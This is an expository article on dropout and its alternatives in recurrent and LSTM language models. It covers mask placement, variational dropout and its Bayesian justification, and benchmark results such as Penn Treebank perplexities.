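# Dropout and its alternatives in recurrent and memory-based generative models

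## What dropout does, and what a model with memory adds

Dropout switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each training step. It is one of many regularisers, which are changes to training meant to help a model do better on data it has not seen. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it for feedforward networks, where signals pass once from input to output, and it soon became a standard tool there. Dropout is harder to use in models that carry information from one moment to the next, such as those that write text a word at a time, because plain dropout often damages the memory they depend on and some of them have no obvious place to apply it. Since 2014 researchers have proposed alternatives, each designed for a particular kind of memory.

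### Overfitting and the dropout procedure

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the layer below by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The function's output is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network's output moves closer to the right answer on a set of examples.

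A network with many weights can fit a small training set in many different ways, most of them bad. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues point out in *Dropout* (2014) that some relationships in the training set are accidents of sampling and will be absent from new data, even from the same source. A network that has fitted these accidents scores well in training but worse on new data, which is called overfitting. To detect it, researchers hold back a validation set, which they also use to choose settings such as the size of the network, and a test set for the final score.

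Dropout intervenes each time a training example passes through. The procedure draws a mask, a vector with a one or a zero for every unit in the layer. Each entry is one with probability q, the keep probability, and zero with probability p = 1 − q, the dropout rate, independently of the rest. Multiplying the activations by the mask sets the dropped units to zero, and the next layer receives only what survives. The corrections to the weights flow back through the surviving units alone, and the next example gets a fresh mask. (Srivastava and colleagues use the letter p for the keep probability, many later papers for the dropout rate, so the formulas need care.)

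At test time every unit is present, whereas on average only a fraction q was present during training, so without a correction the signals reaching the next layer would be too large. The original remedy is to multiply the outgoing weights by q. Most software instead divides the surviving activations by q during training and leaves the test-time network unchanged. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) describes this version under its usual name, inverted dropout.

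In a small example, four units with activations 2, 1, 3 and 4 feed one unit in the next layer through weights 1, 2, 1 and 0.5. Without dropout, the receiving unit gets 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 9. With q = 0.75, one possible mask is (1, 1, 0, 1), which sets the third unit to zero and reduces the sum to 6. The average over all sixteen possible masks, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.75 × 9 = 6.75. The full network gives the same value at test time if its trained weights are multiplied by 0.75. Under inverted dropout, the three remaining activations become 2.67, 1.33 and 5.33, so the sum for this mask is 6 / 0.75 = 8. The average over all masks is then 9, so the weights need no scaling at test time.

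Dropout can reduce test error substantially. Srivastava and colleagues compared regularisers on one architecture using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A penalty on large weights gave a test error of 1.62%, and the same kind of penalty combined with dropout gave 1.25%. On a set of newswire articles, dropout reduced the error from 31.05% to 29.62%, a proportionally smaller improvement. With only 100 or 500 digits to train on, dropout brought no benefit, because the network could memorise them despite the noise. The benefit grew with more data, then shrank as overfitting decreased. Training with dropout also took two to three times as long.

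### DropConnect

Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, moved the mask from the units to the connections. DropConnect sets randomly chosen weights to zero, so the mask becomes a matrix M of the same shape as the weight matrix W. If v stands for the incoming activations, a for the unit's fixed function and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the layer computes

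```
r = a((M ⊙ W) v)
```

With a single receiving unit, as in the example above, dropping the third weight has the same effect as dropping the third unit, because both reduce the sum by 3. The methods differ when a second unit receives the same four activations. Dropout removes the third activation for both receiving units, while DropConnect may remove it for only one.

The finer mask takes a lot of memory. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a batch of 128 examples, the masks would fill 8 gigabytes if stored as ordinary numbers. Wan and colleagues reduced this to 256 megabytes by using one bit per entry. Sharing one mask across the batch would have taken even less memory, but it regularised too weakly. Their results on MNIST, with two layers of 800 units, favour DropConnect but are not conclusive. With rectified linear units, which pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into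 zero, the error was 1.62% with neither method, 1.28% with dropout and 1.20% with DropConnect. With sigmoid units, which map the sum to between 0 and 1, dropout did better, at 1.38% against 1.55%.

### Why dropout helps

Hinton and colleagues offered two explanations for why dropout helps, and both are still in use. One is that dropout prevents co-adaptation. Ordinary training changes each weight to reduce the error given what all the other units are doing, so a unit can end up correcting the mistakes of another specific unit. This may work on the training data but fail on other data. *Pruning-induced phases* gives the example of a digit-reading network in which one unit has specialised in the vertical stroke of a "1". If that unit is always present, the other units don't need to carry any information about vertical strokes. Dropout removes the unit at random during training, so some of the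 others have to carry that information too.

Srivastava and colleagues looked for this effect in autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their own input. Individual units responded to recognisable edges, strokes and spots when the network was trained with dropout, but seemed to detect nothing meaningful when it was trained without it. Because the two autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors on test data, the comparison is stronger evidence that dropout changes what units detect than that this change causes dropout's gain in accuracy.

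*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) makes the link tighter, at least in a small model. It studies a two-layer "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" from noisy labels, a setup simple enough for equations to describe the whole course of training. In the main example, two student units imitate one teacher unit. Each student unit's weights split into a part that points the same way as the teacher's and a random remainder. Without dropout, both units train on the same examples and acquire similar remainders, which reinforce each other in the output. With a keep probability of 0.68, the units sometimes train separately, so their remainders are less alike and the errors partly cancel. Each unit also matches the teacher less closely because it receives fewer updates, but the total error still falls. The best keep probability drops as the labels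 get noisier and stays close to one without label noise, so dropout helps little in this model unless the labels are noisy.

The other explanation is that dropout works like averaging many networks. A network with n units that dropout may remove contains 2^n possible thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights, and each mask selects one of them to train. Averages over many different networks usually predict better than a single network, and the rescaled full network approximates such an average with little computation. Hinton and colleagues showed that the approximation is exact for a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output (a function that turns scores into probabilities), provided the average is a geometric mean.

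In deeper networks rescaling is only approximate, because it gives the next unit the right average input but not, in general, the right average output. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rectified linear unit whose input follows a standard normal distribution. The average input gives an output of 0, while the true average output is about 0.4. This seems to do little harm in practice. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly masked networks to match the rescaled one. In *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, Dhayalkar (2025) proved within his own model that the thinned networks that generalise well form large connected clusters, and that their number grows exponentially with the width of the network. That would help explain why random masking so easily produces networks that generalise well.

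The two explanations are compatible, but both were developed for networks in which the disturbance from a dropout mask does not carry over to the next example. In a model with memory, a disturbance at one step is part of the input to the next.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

The lecture slides *RNNs and LSTMs* define a recurrent network as any network with a cycle among its connections, so that a unit's value depends, directly or indirectly, on its own earlier outputs. In the simplest version the network reads a sequence one element at a time and computes

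```
h_t = f(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)
```

Here x_t is the input at step t (for text, a vector representing the current word), f is a squashing function such as tanh, and b is a vector of constants learned in training. The recurrent state h_t is the set of numbers the model carries forward as its summary of the past. The matrix U holds the recurrent connections, from the state at one step to the state at the next. W, U and b are the same at every step. Since h_(t-1) depends on h_(t-2), and so on back, the state can in principle reflect every earlier input. Training usually treats the steps as the layers of one very deep network and sends the corrections back through all of them, a method called backpropagation through time.

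In practice the memory is short. Old information goes through U and the squashing function again at every step, and Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, notes that standard recurrent networks cannot store it for very long. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent design that adds a separate store, the memory cell c_t. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, use the following common form, in which σ squashes its argument into the range from 0 to 1:

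```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)        input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)        forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)        output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t-1) + b_g)     new content

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

(The forget gate f_t is unrelated to the function f above.) The line for c_t matters most. It scales the old content by the forget gate and adds new content, scaled by the input gate. The old content passes from c_(t-1) to c_t without going through a weight matrix or a squashing function. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, a cell that holds 3 still holds 3 a hundred steps later. If the forget gate is 0.5 and there is no new input, the same cell holds less than 0.003 after ten steps.

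An LSTM's recurrent state thus has two parts: the cell, which changes by scaling and addition, and h_t, which passes through the U matrices and sets the gates at the next step. A designer can add noise to the inputs, h_(t-1), the weights in U, the new content g_t or the cell itself. This choice matters more than the choice between masking units and masking weights in a feedforward layer, which made a modest difference, because the position of the mask determines whether the LSTM retains its memory.

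### Generating and scoring sequences

A generative sequence model assigns a probability to each possible next element, given the elements before it. A recurrent network does this by passing h_t to an output layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. To produce text, a program draws a word at random according to those probabilities, feeds it back as the next input, and repeats. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its elements, and training raises that probability for real sequences.

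Graves observes that a model that generates each element from only its last few outputs has little chance of recovering from a mistake. A model with a longer memory can also use what came before the mistake.

The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives each next word, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives three successive words of a test text the probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms are 2, 1 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. This is the uncertainty of an even choice among four words. Papers on models that predict single characters report bits per character, the average negative base-2 log-probability of each character.

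Most of the early results use the Penn Treebank. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, describe the original as more than 4.5 million words of American English, annotated for grammar. Language modellers use a much smaller extract from the Wall Street Journal, in a version prepared by Tomas Mikolov. According to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), it has 929,000 words for training, 73,000 for validation and 82,000 for testing. The text is in lower case, without punctuation, and with N in place of numbers. One "unknown" token replaces every word outside the 10,000 most frequent.

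Words in the test data average about 5.6 characters, so Graves calculates perplexity as roughly 2 to the power of 5.6 times the bits per character. Small differences in bits therefore become large differences in perplexity. His word-level LSTM scored 1.27 bits per character without a regulariser and 1.25 with random noise on its weights, or perplexities of 138 and 126.

That LSTM had about 54 million weights, or nearly 60 for every word of training text, and it overfitted easily. This makes the Penn Treebank a sensitive test of regularisers but a poor guide to what happens when data are plentiful. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) reports a record score on it for character-level modelling but advises against using it for that purpose, because the text has no capitals, punctuation or numerals and a closed vocabulary, which makes the ends of words too easy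 to predict.

### Three obstacles

A random mask can fail in a model with memory for three reasons. The most familiar is that it corrupts a memory the model reuses at every step. Zaremba and colleagues argue that dropout on the recurrent connections makes it difficult for an LSTM to store information for long, and Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, also attribute the problem to noise at each step. The second reason is delay. In the dynamic Boltzmann machine, a generative model of binary time series, a signal from one unit waits in a first-in first-out queue for a fixed number of steps before it reaches another, so masking the sender does not affect signals already in the queue. The third reason is the learning rule. The same machine learns from an exactly computed gradient, without sampling from the model and, as *Learning dynamic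 Boltzmann machines with spike-timing dependent plasticity* (2015) explains, without backpropagation through time, so there is no obvious step at which to apply a mask. Dasgupta, Yoshizumi and Osogami (2016), in *Regularized Dynamic Boltzmann Machine with Delay Pruning*, say that the machine's unusual structure and learning rule make dropout and DropConnect difficult to apply, but they ran both for comparison, so they mean that the methods perform poorly, not that they cannot be used.

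## LSTM language models: dropout kept off the recurrent connections

The first researchers to use dropout in recurrent networks kept it off the recurrent connections. They based this choice on an argument, and none of the three groups whose work set the practice reported testing dropout on those connections. Later experiments support part of the argument. Fresh random masks on an LSTM's memory cell seriously harm language modelling, though not every task, and masks elsewhere in the recurrent loop do much less harm.

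### The first recurrent networks with dropout

Pachitariu and Sahani (2013), in *Regularization and nonlinearities for neural language models*, trained two models of 512 units each on the Penn Treebank. One was an ordinary recurrent network. In the other, the impulse-response language model, each unit's only recurrent connection was to itself, with a learned weight between −1 and 1 and no squashing function. A past word's contribution to a unit therefore shrinks by the same factor at every step. With a weight of 0.98, a little over a third of it remains after 50 words, and some units in the trained model had memories about that long.

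They applied dropout, at a rate of 0.5, only between the state and the output layer, "to avoid introducing instabilities into the recurrent part". Dropout lowered the simpler model's test perplexity from 137 to 109, and fixing the length of each unit's weight vector brought it to 102.5. Together, the two methods lowered the ordinary network's perplexity from 126 to 107. The same methods did not help on two much larger collections of text, one of them with 15 million words.

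Pham, Bluche and colleagues (2013), in *Dropout improves Recurrent Neural Networks for Handwriting Recognition*, also kept dropout off the recurrent connections, in LSTMs that scan an image of handwriting in four directions. Their reason was also a conjecture. They wrote, "We believe that random dropout should not affect the recurrent connections", because the network would otherwise lose its ability to model sequences. With a dropout rate of 0.5 on the outputs of all three LSTM levels, the share of characters misread in French words fell from 14.5% to 8.6% for a network of the same size. Dropout hurt when the network was too small for its data. On a large Arabic collection, it raised the error from 12.8% to 15.7% for a network with 30 units at the top level, but lowered it from 13.1% to 11.0% for one with 200.

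*On Fast Dropout and its Applicability to Recurrent Networks* (Bayer, Osendorfer and colleagues, 2013) called dropout's changes to a recurrent network's dynamics "quite dramatic". Zaremba and colleagues paraphrased this as a claim that recurrence amplifies noise. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) later described these remarks as "a considerable body of work" demonstrating the harm, which overstates what the early papers contain.

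### How fresh masks erase a stored value

In the earlier example, an LSTM cell keeps the value 3 because its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0. If the cell is multiplied by a fresh dropout mask at every step, with keep probability q = 0.5, the value survives one step with probability 1/2, two steps with probability 1/4 and ten steps with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. Once a mask zeroes the cell, it stays at zero because the input gate lets nothing new in.

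A value survives n steps with probability q^n. A lower dropout rate only delays the loss. With q = 0.9, about 35% of values last ten steps but only 0.5% last fifty. Storing the same value in a hundred cells helps a little, but at q = 0.5 the chance that at least one still holds it after ten steps is about 9%. The usual rescaling, inverted dropout, doesn't fix the problem either. At q = 0.5 it doubles the surviving value at each step, so after ten steps the cell holds 0 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and 3,072 in the remaining one. The average is still 3, but no single training pass gives a value near 3.

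Semeniuta, Severyn and Barth (2016), in *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss*, ran the missing comparison on the Penn Treebank, using one layer of 256 cells. Test perplexity was 125.2 with no dropout and 89.5 with non-recurrent dropout alone. Adding fresh masks on the cell to non-recurrent dropout raised perplexity to 105.8 at a dropout rate of 0.25 and to 130.1 at 0.5, which is worse than using no dropout. Without non-recurrent dropout, however, the masks on the cell lowered perplexity from 125.2 to 108.7 and 116.5 at the same two rates, so even a regulariser that destroys memory can be better than none when a network overfits badly.

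The effect of dropout also depends on which part of the recurrent state is masked. When Semeniuta and colleagues applied fresh masks to h_(t-1) and left the cell alone, perplexity changed little at a rate of 0.25 (88.4 against 89.5) and rose only to 92.5 at a rate of 0.5. The survival calculation does not apply to h_(t-1), because a zero there disturbs one update and leaves the stored value in place. The evidence against masking the cell is therefore strong for language, but it does not justify a warning against dropout on all recurrent connections.

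The effect of dropout on memory cells depends on the task, as speech recognition shows. In *Improving LSTM-CTC based ASR performance in domains with limited training data*, Billa (2017) applied a new dropout mask to the cells at each time step, at a rate of 0.2, and calculated that this would reset about 99% of the cells within 20 steps. Each step covered 30 milliseconds, so a cell could hold information for at most about 600 milliseconds. Word error still fell from 10.72% to 9.07%, roughly the same as with non-recurrent dropout (9.17%), and using both lowered it to 8.60%. Masking that spared the stored content lowered it slightly further, to 8.55%. These results come from one dropout rate and one set of recordings, but they fit the idea that recognising speech sounds needs a much shorter memory than predicting words. Billa's network also processed each recording in both directions, so it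 had context from both sides of every sound.

### The remedy and the path argument

Zaremba and colleagues arrived at the same placement as Pham's group independently and turned it into a general recipe for LSTMs. They stacked several LSTM layers, each taking as its input the output of the layer below. If l numbers the layers and D stands for dropout with a fresh mask, layer l computes its input gate as

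```
i_t^l = σ(W_i D(h_t^(l-1)) + U_i h_(t-1)^l + b_i)
```

The equations for the forget gate, the output gate and the new content change in the same way, while those for the cell and the output stay the same. Each layer has its own weights, and h_t^0 is the vector for the current word. The only change from the ordinary LSTM is that D applies to the input from the layer below, but not to the terms from the previous step, h_(t-1)^l and c_(t-1)^l. One more mask applies to the top layer's output before the softmax.

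They justify this by tracing a piece of information through the network. Suppose a word read at step t − 2 affects the prediction at step t + 2. The information has to move up from the word vector into layer 1, from each layer to the next, and from layer L to the output. It also has to move four steps forward in time, which it can do in any layer. Every route therefore includes exactly L + 1 upward moves, each with a dropout mask, and the moves through time have no mask. In a two-layer network, dropout corrupts the information three times, however many time steps it travels.

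With q = 0.5, a route through one particular unit at each level stays open with probability 1/8. If the cells also had fresh masks, each step through time would halve this probability again. Information gets through more reliably than 1/8 suggests because the layers spread it over hundreds of units. A cell also keeps its content when a mask blocks the way up, so the same content may get through at the next step, under a new mask. Only the word vector has a single chance to enter the network.

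The count shows that the damage from dropout no longer grows with distance in time. An LSTM may still fail to learn to retain information, because its forget gates can discard anything.

### Results on text, speech and images

On the Penn Treebank, Zaremba and colleagues compared two-layer LSTMs of three sizes:

| Network | Dropout rate | Passes through the training data | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
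| 200 units per layer | none | 13 | 114.5 |
| 650 units per layer (medium) | 0.5 | 39 | 82.7 |
| 1,500 units per layer (large) | 0.65 | 55 | 78.4 |

The best earlier result for a single model in their comparison was 100.0. The unregularised network is small because larger ones overfitted, so the table mixes the effect of dropout with that of size. Gal and Ghahramani later trained the two bigger networks without dropout, stopping early to limit overfitting, and obtained 121.7 for the medium network and 127.4 for the large one. Dropout therefore lowered perplexity by 39 points for the medium network and 49 for the large one. The large network outperformed the medium one only with dropout.

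Dropout also helped on other tasks, though the gains were smaller. For speech, the group used 93,000 recorded utterances in Icelandic and measured how often the LSTM correctly identified the sound in a short slice of audio. With dropout, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 69.4% on the training data and rose from 68.9% to 70.5% on the validation data, as expected from an effective regulariser. In English-to-French translation, dropout lowered the perplexity of an LSTM with four layers of 1,000 units from 5.8 to 5.0. It also raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 25.9 to 29.03, but an older phrase-based system scored 33.30.

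The translation data contained more than 300 million words in each language, so this gain seems at odds with Pachitariu and Sahani finding none at 15 million. The dropout rate may be part of the reason, since Pachitariu and Sahani specified 0.5 and the best rate in the translation experiment was 0.2. But the networks and training methods also differed, and nobody varied these factors one at a time.

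The results were least favourable to dropout in image captioning, where it improved a single-layer LSTM from a perplexity of 8.47 to 7.99 and from a BLEU score of 23.5 to 24.3. Averaging ten unregularised models gave 7.5 and 24.4, which is clearly better on perplexity and level on BLEU. Zaremba and colleagues concluded that the main effect of dropout here was to make one model as good as an ensemble. This is useful because one model takes far less computation to run than ten. The conclusion also agrees with the explanation of dropout as an approximate average over many networks.

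On the Penn Treebank, the same explanation accounts for less of the gain. Averaging ten unregularised LSTMs gave a perplexity of 80.0, slightly worse than one large LSTM with dropout, and averaging ten of the large LSTMs with dropout lowered it to 69.5. Part of dropout's advantage there came from making large networks usable, which averaging small ones could not do.

### The recurrent weights stay unregularised

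The method protects the LSTM's memory by applying no dropout mask to the recurrent matrices U_i, U_f, U_o and U_g. In the large Penn Treebank network, these matrices contain 18 million of the roughly 66 million weights, or about 19 for every word of training text. Dropout noise from the layer below affects their training indirectly, but nothing stops them from fitting chance patterns in word order.

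Measurements by Pham and colleagues suggest that the regularising effect is local. With dropout on the top LSTM level, the weights after the mask shrank, much as they would under a penalty on large weights, while those inside the LSTM, before the mask, grew. On the French data, their measure of weight size fell from 0.193 to 0.120 for the weights after the mask and rose from 0.200 to 0.263 for those before it. The English and Arabic data showed the same pattern. The group's explanation was that units emit stronger signals when some of their neighbours may be missing.

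Gal and Ghahramani found that LSTMs with non-recurrent dropout still overfitted when predicting film review scores from a collection of only 5,000 reviews. Their own method, which keeps the same mask throughout a sequence and also applies dropout to the recurrent connections, did not overfit. Pham's co-authors Bluche, Louradour and Kermorvant (2015) reported further improvement from better positions for the mask relative to the LSTM units in *Where to Apply Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks for Handwriting Recognition?* According to Labach and colleagues, most later research focused on the recurrent connections because ordinary dropout already worked for the others.

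The 2014 recipe has nevertheless lasted, partly because it is easy to use. The *LSTM* module in PyTorch, a popular software library, has a dropout setting that masks the output of every layer except the last and never masks the recurrent state. In a network with L layers, this covers L − 1 of the L + 1 places where the recipe applies dropout, and users have to add the masks on the input and the final output themselves.

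In *Lightweight Gated Recurrent Unit Variants for Real-Time Channel Prediction*, Christodoulides, Deliparaschos and colleagues (July 2026) trained gated recurrent units to predict the strength of a radio channel from its recent past. These networks are a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate memory cell. They applied dropout only to the non-recurrent inputs, with a fresh mask at each step, because masks on the recurrent connections could "disrupt the temporal continuity" that the network has to capture. An automatic search chose the dropout rate, which was 0.4787 in one experiment.

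The network in that experiment has 240 units and receives four numbers at each step, of which dropout removes about two. Recurrent weights make up 172,800 of its 177,364 parameters, so the recipe leaves 97% of the parameters without a mask.

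## One mask for the whole sequence: from variational dropout to recursive reasoning models

A program can apply dropout to a recurrent connection without adding fresh noise at every step if it draws one mask and reuses it for the whole sequence. Two groups proposed this in 2015. Moon, Choi and colleagues applied a fixed mask to the LSTM's memory cell, while Gal and Ghahramani applied one to the inputs to its gates and derived it from a Bayesian argument. Gal and Ghahramani's method improved on the best language models of the time, but later comparisons suggest that the fixed mask contributed little to the improvement, and critics have shown that the Bayesian argument does not require a fixed mask.

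### Masking the cell or the inputs to the gates

Moon and colleagues designed their method, RNNDrop, for speech recognition. It multiplies the updated memory cell by a mask m:

```
c_t = m ⊙ (f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t)
```

The mask has no subscript t because it stays the same at every step. A stored value therefore survives n steps with probability q instead of q^n. During each sequence the network is a smaller LSTM. At q = 0.5, about half its cells are missing, a different half for the next sequence, and the memory of the others is undisturbed. RNNDrop still has a scaling problem, because the usual test-time correction for dropout applies again at every step and makes the memory fade.

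Gal and Ghahramani's method, usually called variational dropout, leaves the cell alone and masks what the gates receive. The input gate becomes

```
i_t = σ(W_i (z_x ⊙ x_t) + U_i (z_h ⊙ h_(t-1)) + b_i)
```

and the forget gate, the output gate and the new content change in the same way. The masks z_x and z_h stay fixed for the whole sequence. If z_h has a zero for some unit, that unit's cell still stores and releases information, and its output still goes up to the next layer. But no gate in its own layer receives that output at the next step, so for the whole sequence the gates have to work without it.

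The four sets of equations can share one pair of masks or each use their own. Sharing is faster because a program can then compute all four with one large matrix product. In the larger of the two networks that Gal and Ghahramani trained, sharing raised the speed from 1,600 to 2,400 words per second. Unlike RNNDrop, the method also works in simple recurrent networks, which have no cell to mask.

### From random weights to a repeated mask

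A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as uncertain, whereas ordinary training looks for a single best value for each one. It starts with a prior distribution p(ω) over all the weights ω. The training data update the prior to a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. In Gal and Ghahramani's model, the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero.

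Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution r(ω) and adjusts r to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log r minus the log of the other distribution, taken over draws from r. Making the divergence from the posterior small is equivalent to minimising

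```
L = - Σ_i E_r[ log p(y_i | x_i, ω) ] + KL( r(ω) || p(ω) )
```

where x_i is a training sequence, y_i its correct output and E_r an average over draws from r. The first term is large when the network predicts badly, and the second when r strays far from the prior.

In a recurrent network the prediction comes from applying one function f over and over:

```
f(x_T, f(x_(T-1), ... f(x_1, h_0) ... ))
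```

Every f in this nested expression uses the same weights ω, and the average over ω is outside the expression. To estimate the average from a single sample, the program therefore draws ω once and uses it for the whole sequence.

What remains is to choose r so that drawing weights amounts to dropout. Gal and Ghahramani group together the weights that leave one unit, which form a column of the matrix U in the notation used here. For column k they set

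```
r(u_k) = p N(0, σ²I) + q N(m_k, σ²I)
```

Here N(m, σ²I) is a normal distribution centred on m, σ is very small, and training adjusts m_k. A draw from r puts the column close to zero with probability p and close to m_k with probability q. Setting column k of U to zero changes the product U h in the same way as setting entry k of h to zero. For example, if h is (2, 1) and one row of U is (3, 5), the product is 11, and it falls to 6 whether the 5 or the 1 becomes zero. So a draw of the weights acts as a dropout mask on the units, and one draw per sequence gives one mask per sequence.

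The KL term is approximately weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the m_k. The derivation therefore includes weight decay alongside the mask, whereas Zaremba's group had used no weight decay.

### Dropping word types

The same reasoning applies to the word vectors, which are also weights. The embedding matrix, which has one vector for each word in the vocabulary, holds 15 million of the roughly 66 million weights in Zaremba's large network. Language modellers often left this matrix unregularised.

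Treating each word's vector as one group means dropping a word everywhere in the sequence or nowhere. If the mask drops "the" from "the ship left the port", the network receives "_ ship left _ port". It can never receive "_ ship left the port", with only one "the" missing. The mask therefore removes word types rather than individual occurrences, or tokens. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that this discourages the model from relying on any single word. The method takes little computation because a program only has to draw a mask for the words that occur in the sequence.

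### How much the Penn Treebank results owe to each part

Gal and Ghahramani took over Zaremba's two larger networks and most of the training settings. RNNDrop, as they ran it, also had dropout on the inputs and outputs. Test perplexities were as follows, with separate masks for each gate in the last two rows:

| Regulariser | Medium network (650 units per layer) | Large network (1,500 units per layer) |
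|---|---|---|
| None, training stopped early | 121.7 | 127.4 |
| RNNDrop | 97.0 | 118.7 |
| RNNDrop with word-type dropout | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| Non-recurrent dropout | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Variational dropout, one rescaled pass | 79.7 | 75.2 |
| Variational dropout, average of 1,000 masked passes | 78.6 | 73.4 |

The last row uses dropout at test time as well. The program runs the text through the network 1,000 times with different masks and averages the predicted probabilities, which in the Bayesian reading is an average over plausible weights. The result of 73.4 was the best for a single model on the Penn Treebank. Averaging ten such networks gave 68.7, which Zaremba's group had needed 38 networks to reach.

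Variational dropout beats non-recurrent dropout by 3.2 points in the large network before averaging. That gain comes from the combined effect of a fixed mask, masks on the recurrent connections, word-type dropout, weight decay and a new search for the best dropout rates. Gal and Ghahramani do not report results for non-recurrent dropout with word-type dropout and weight decay, the comparison that would isolate the effect of the recurrent mask.

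Word-type dropout could plausibly account for the whole gain. Adding it to RNNDrop lowered the large network's perplexity by 32.7 points, ten times that gain. Without it, that network began to overfit after 16 passes through the data. But Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, found that word-type dropout brought no improvement when added to ordinary input dropout. They tuned their settings much more thoroughly and used smaller networks, of 10 and 24 million weights, which may have left less overfitting in the word vectors for it to reduce.

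In the tests on film reviews, the effect of dropout on the recurrent connections seemed to depend on whether the word vectors also had dropout. Without it, a higher recurrent dropout rate made overfitting worse, which Gal and Ghahramani think was due to the unregularised word vectors. With a rate of 0.5 on the word vectors, a higher recurrent rate made the network more resistant to overfitting, as one would expect. Test error also differed significantly between weight decay settings, and stronger decay did better. Awkwardly for the method, the lowest test error among the gated recurrent units came from a network with no regulariser, at the end of its second pass through the data.

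### Fixed masks against fresh ones

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change only how often the program draws the mask. Semeniuta and colleagues ran their Penn Treebank comparison with fixed masks as well as fresh ones. With non-recurrent dropout also in use, the test perplexities were as follows, against 89.5 for no recurrent mask:

| Position of the recurrent mask | Dropout rate | Fresh mask at each step | One mask per sequence |
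|---|---|---|---|
| Previous output h_(t-1), as in variational dropout | 0.25 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Previous output h_(t-1), as in variational dropout | 0.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Memory cell, as in RNNDrop | 0.25 | 105.8 | 99.9 |
| Memory cell, as in RNNDrop | 0.5 | 130.1 | 117.4 |

Fixing the mask recovers some of the performance lost by applying dropout to the cell, but the result is still much worse than 89.5. It makes no useful difference on h_(t-1), where even fresh masks leave the stored value in place. When Semeniuta and colleagues removed the non-recurrent dropout, fresh masks did better even on the cell, scoring 108.7 against 113.0 for a fixed mask at a rate of 0.25.

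Melis and colleagues found a small advantage for fixed masks in their better-tuned networks. With one layer, test perplexity was 57.5 with fixed masks and 58.6 with fresh ones. With four layers, it was 56.0 and 56.9. They contrast this with an advantage of about 15 points that they read from one of Gal and Ghahramani's plots. But that plot compares full variational dropout with non-recurrent dropout, so most of those points may come from changes other than the fixed masks.

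Gal and Ghahramani's appendix contains a closer test, using the film reviews. They applied dropout only to the inputs and outputs, once with fixed masks and once with fresh ones, and the two networks performed identically.

The clearest case for fixing the mask comes from speech recognition. In *Dropout Approaches for LSTM Based Speech Recognition Systems*, Billa compared fresh and fixed masks for non-recurrent dropout on 100 hours of recorded English. Word error was 9.17% with fresh masks and 8.63% with fixed ones. When fresh masks were also applied to the memory cell, the order reversed, with 8.60% for fresh non-recurrent masks and 8.85% for fixed ones. So the better choice depends on what other noise the network receives, even within the same task and recordings.

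### Objections to the Bayesian reading

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) identified and largely repaired a mathematical gap in the derivation. As implemented, dropout sets a group of weights to exactly zero or exactly m_k, so r puts all its probability on isolated points. A normal prior gives each of those points zero probability. The KL divergence is undefined when r gives probability to something the prior rules out, so the second term of the objective is undefined.

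Giving each point a little width σ, as the formula for r does, avoids the problem only for as long as σ stays above zero. A single weight shows what happens as it shrinks. If the prior is a standard normal distribution and σ is small compared with m, then

```
KL ≈ - log σ + q m²/2 + constant
```

The first term grows without limit as σ shrinks, from 4.6 when σ is 0.01 to 9.2 when σ is 0.0001. But it does not contain m, so it does not affect how training changes m. The second term is weight decay. Hron and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They showed that when the growing part is subtracted, the divergence approaches a limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. The gradients of that limit are the ones Gal and Ghahramani had been using, so the training procedure stays the same.

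In standard variational inference, the objective is a bound on how probable the model makes the data, and researchers can use it to choose the settings of the prior. The quasi-KL repair does not provide such a bound. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why people who use dropout have to find the strength of weight decay by trial and error on validation data. They also criticize priors that do not add up to a total probability of one, but this criticism concerns Gaussian dropout, a separate method that multiplies activations by normally distributed noise and is also known as variational dropout.

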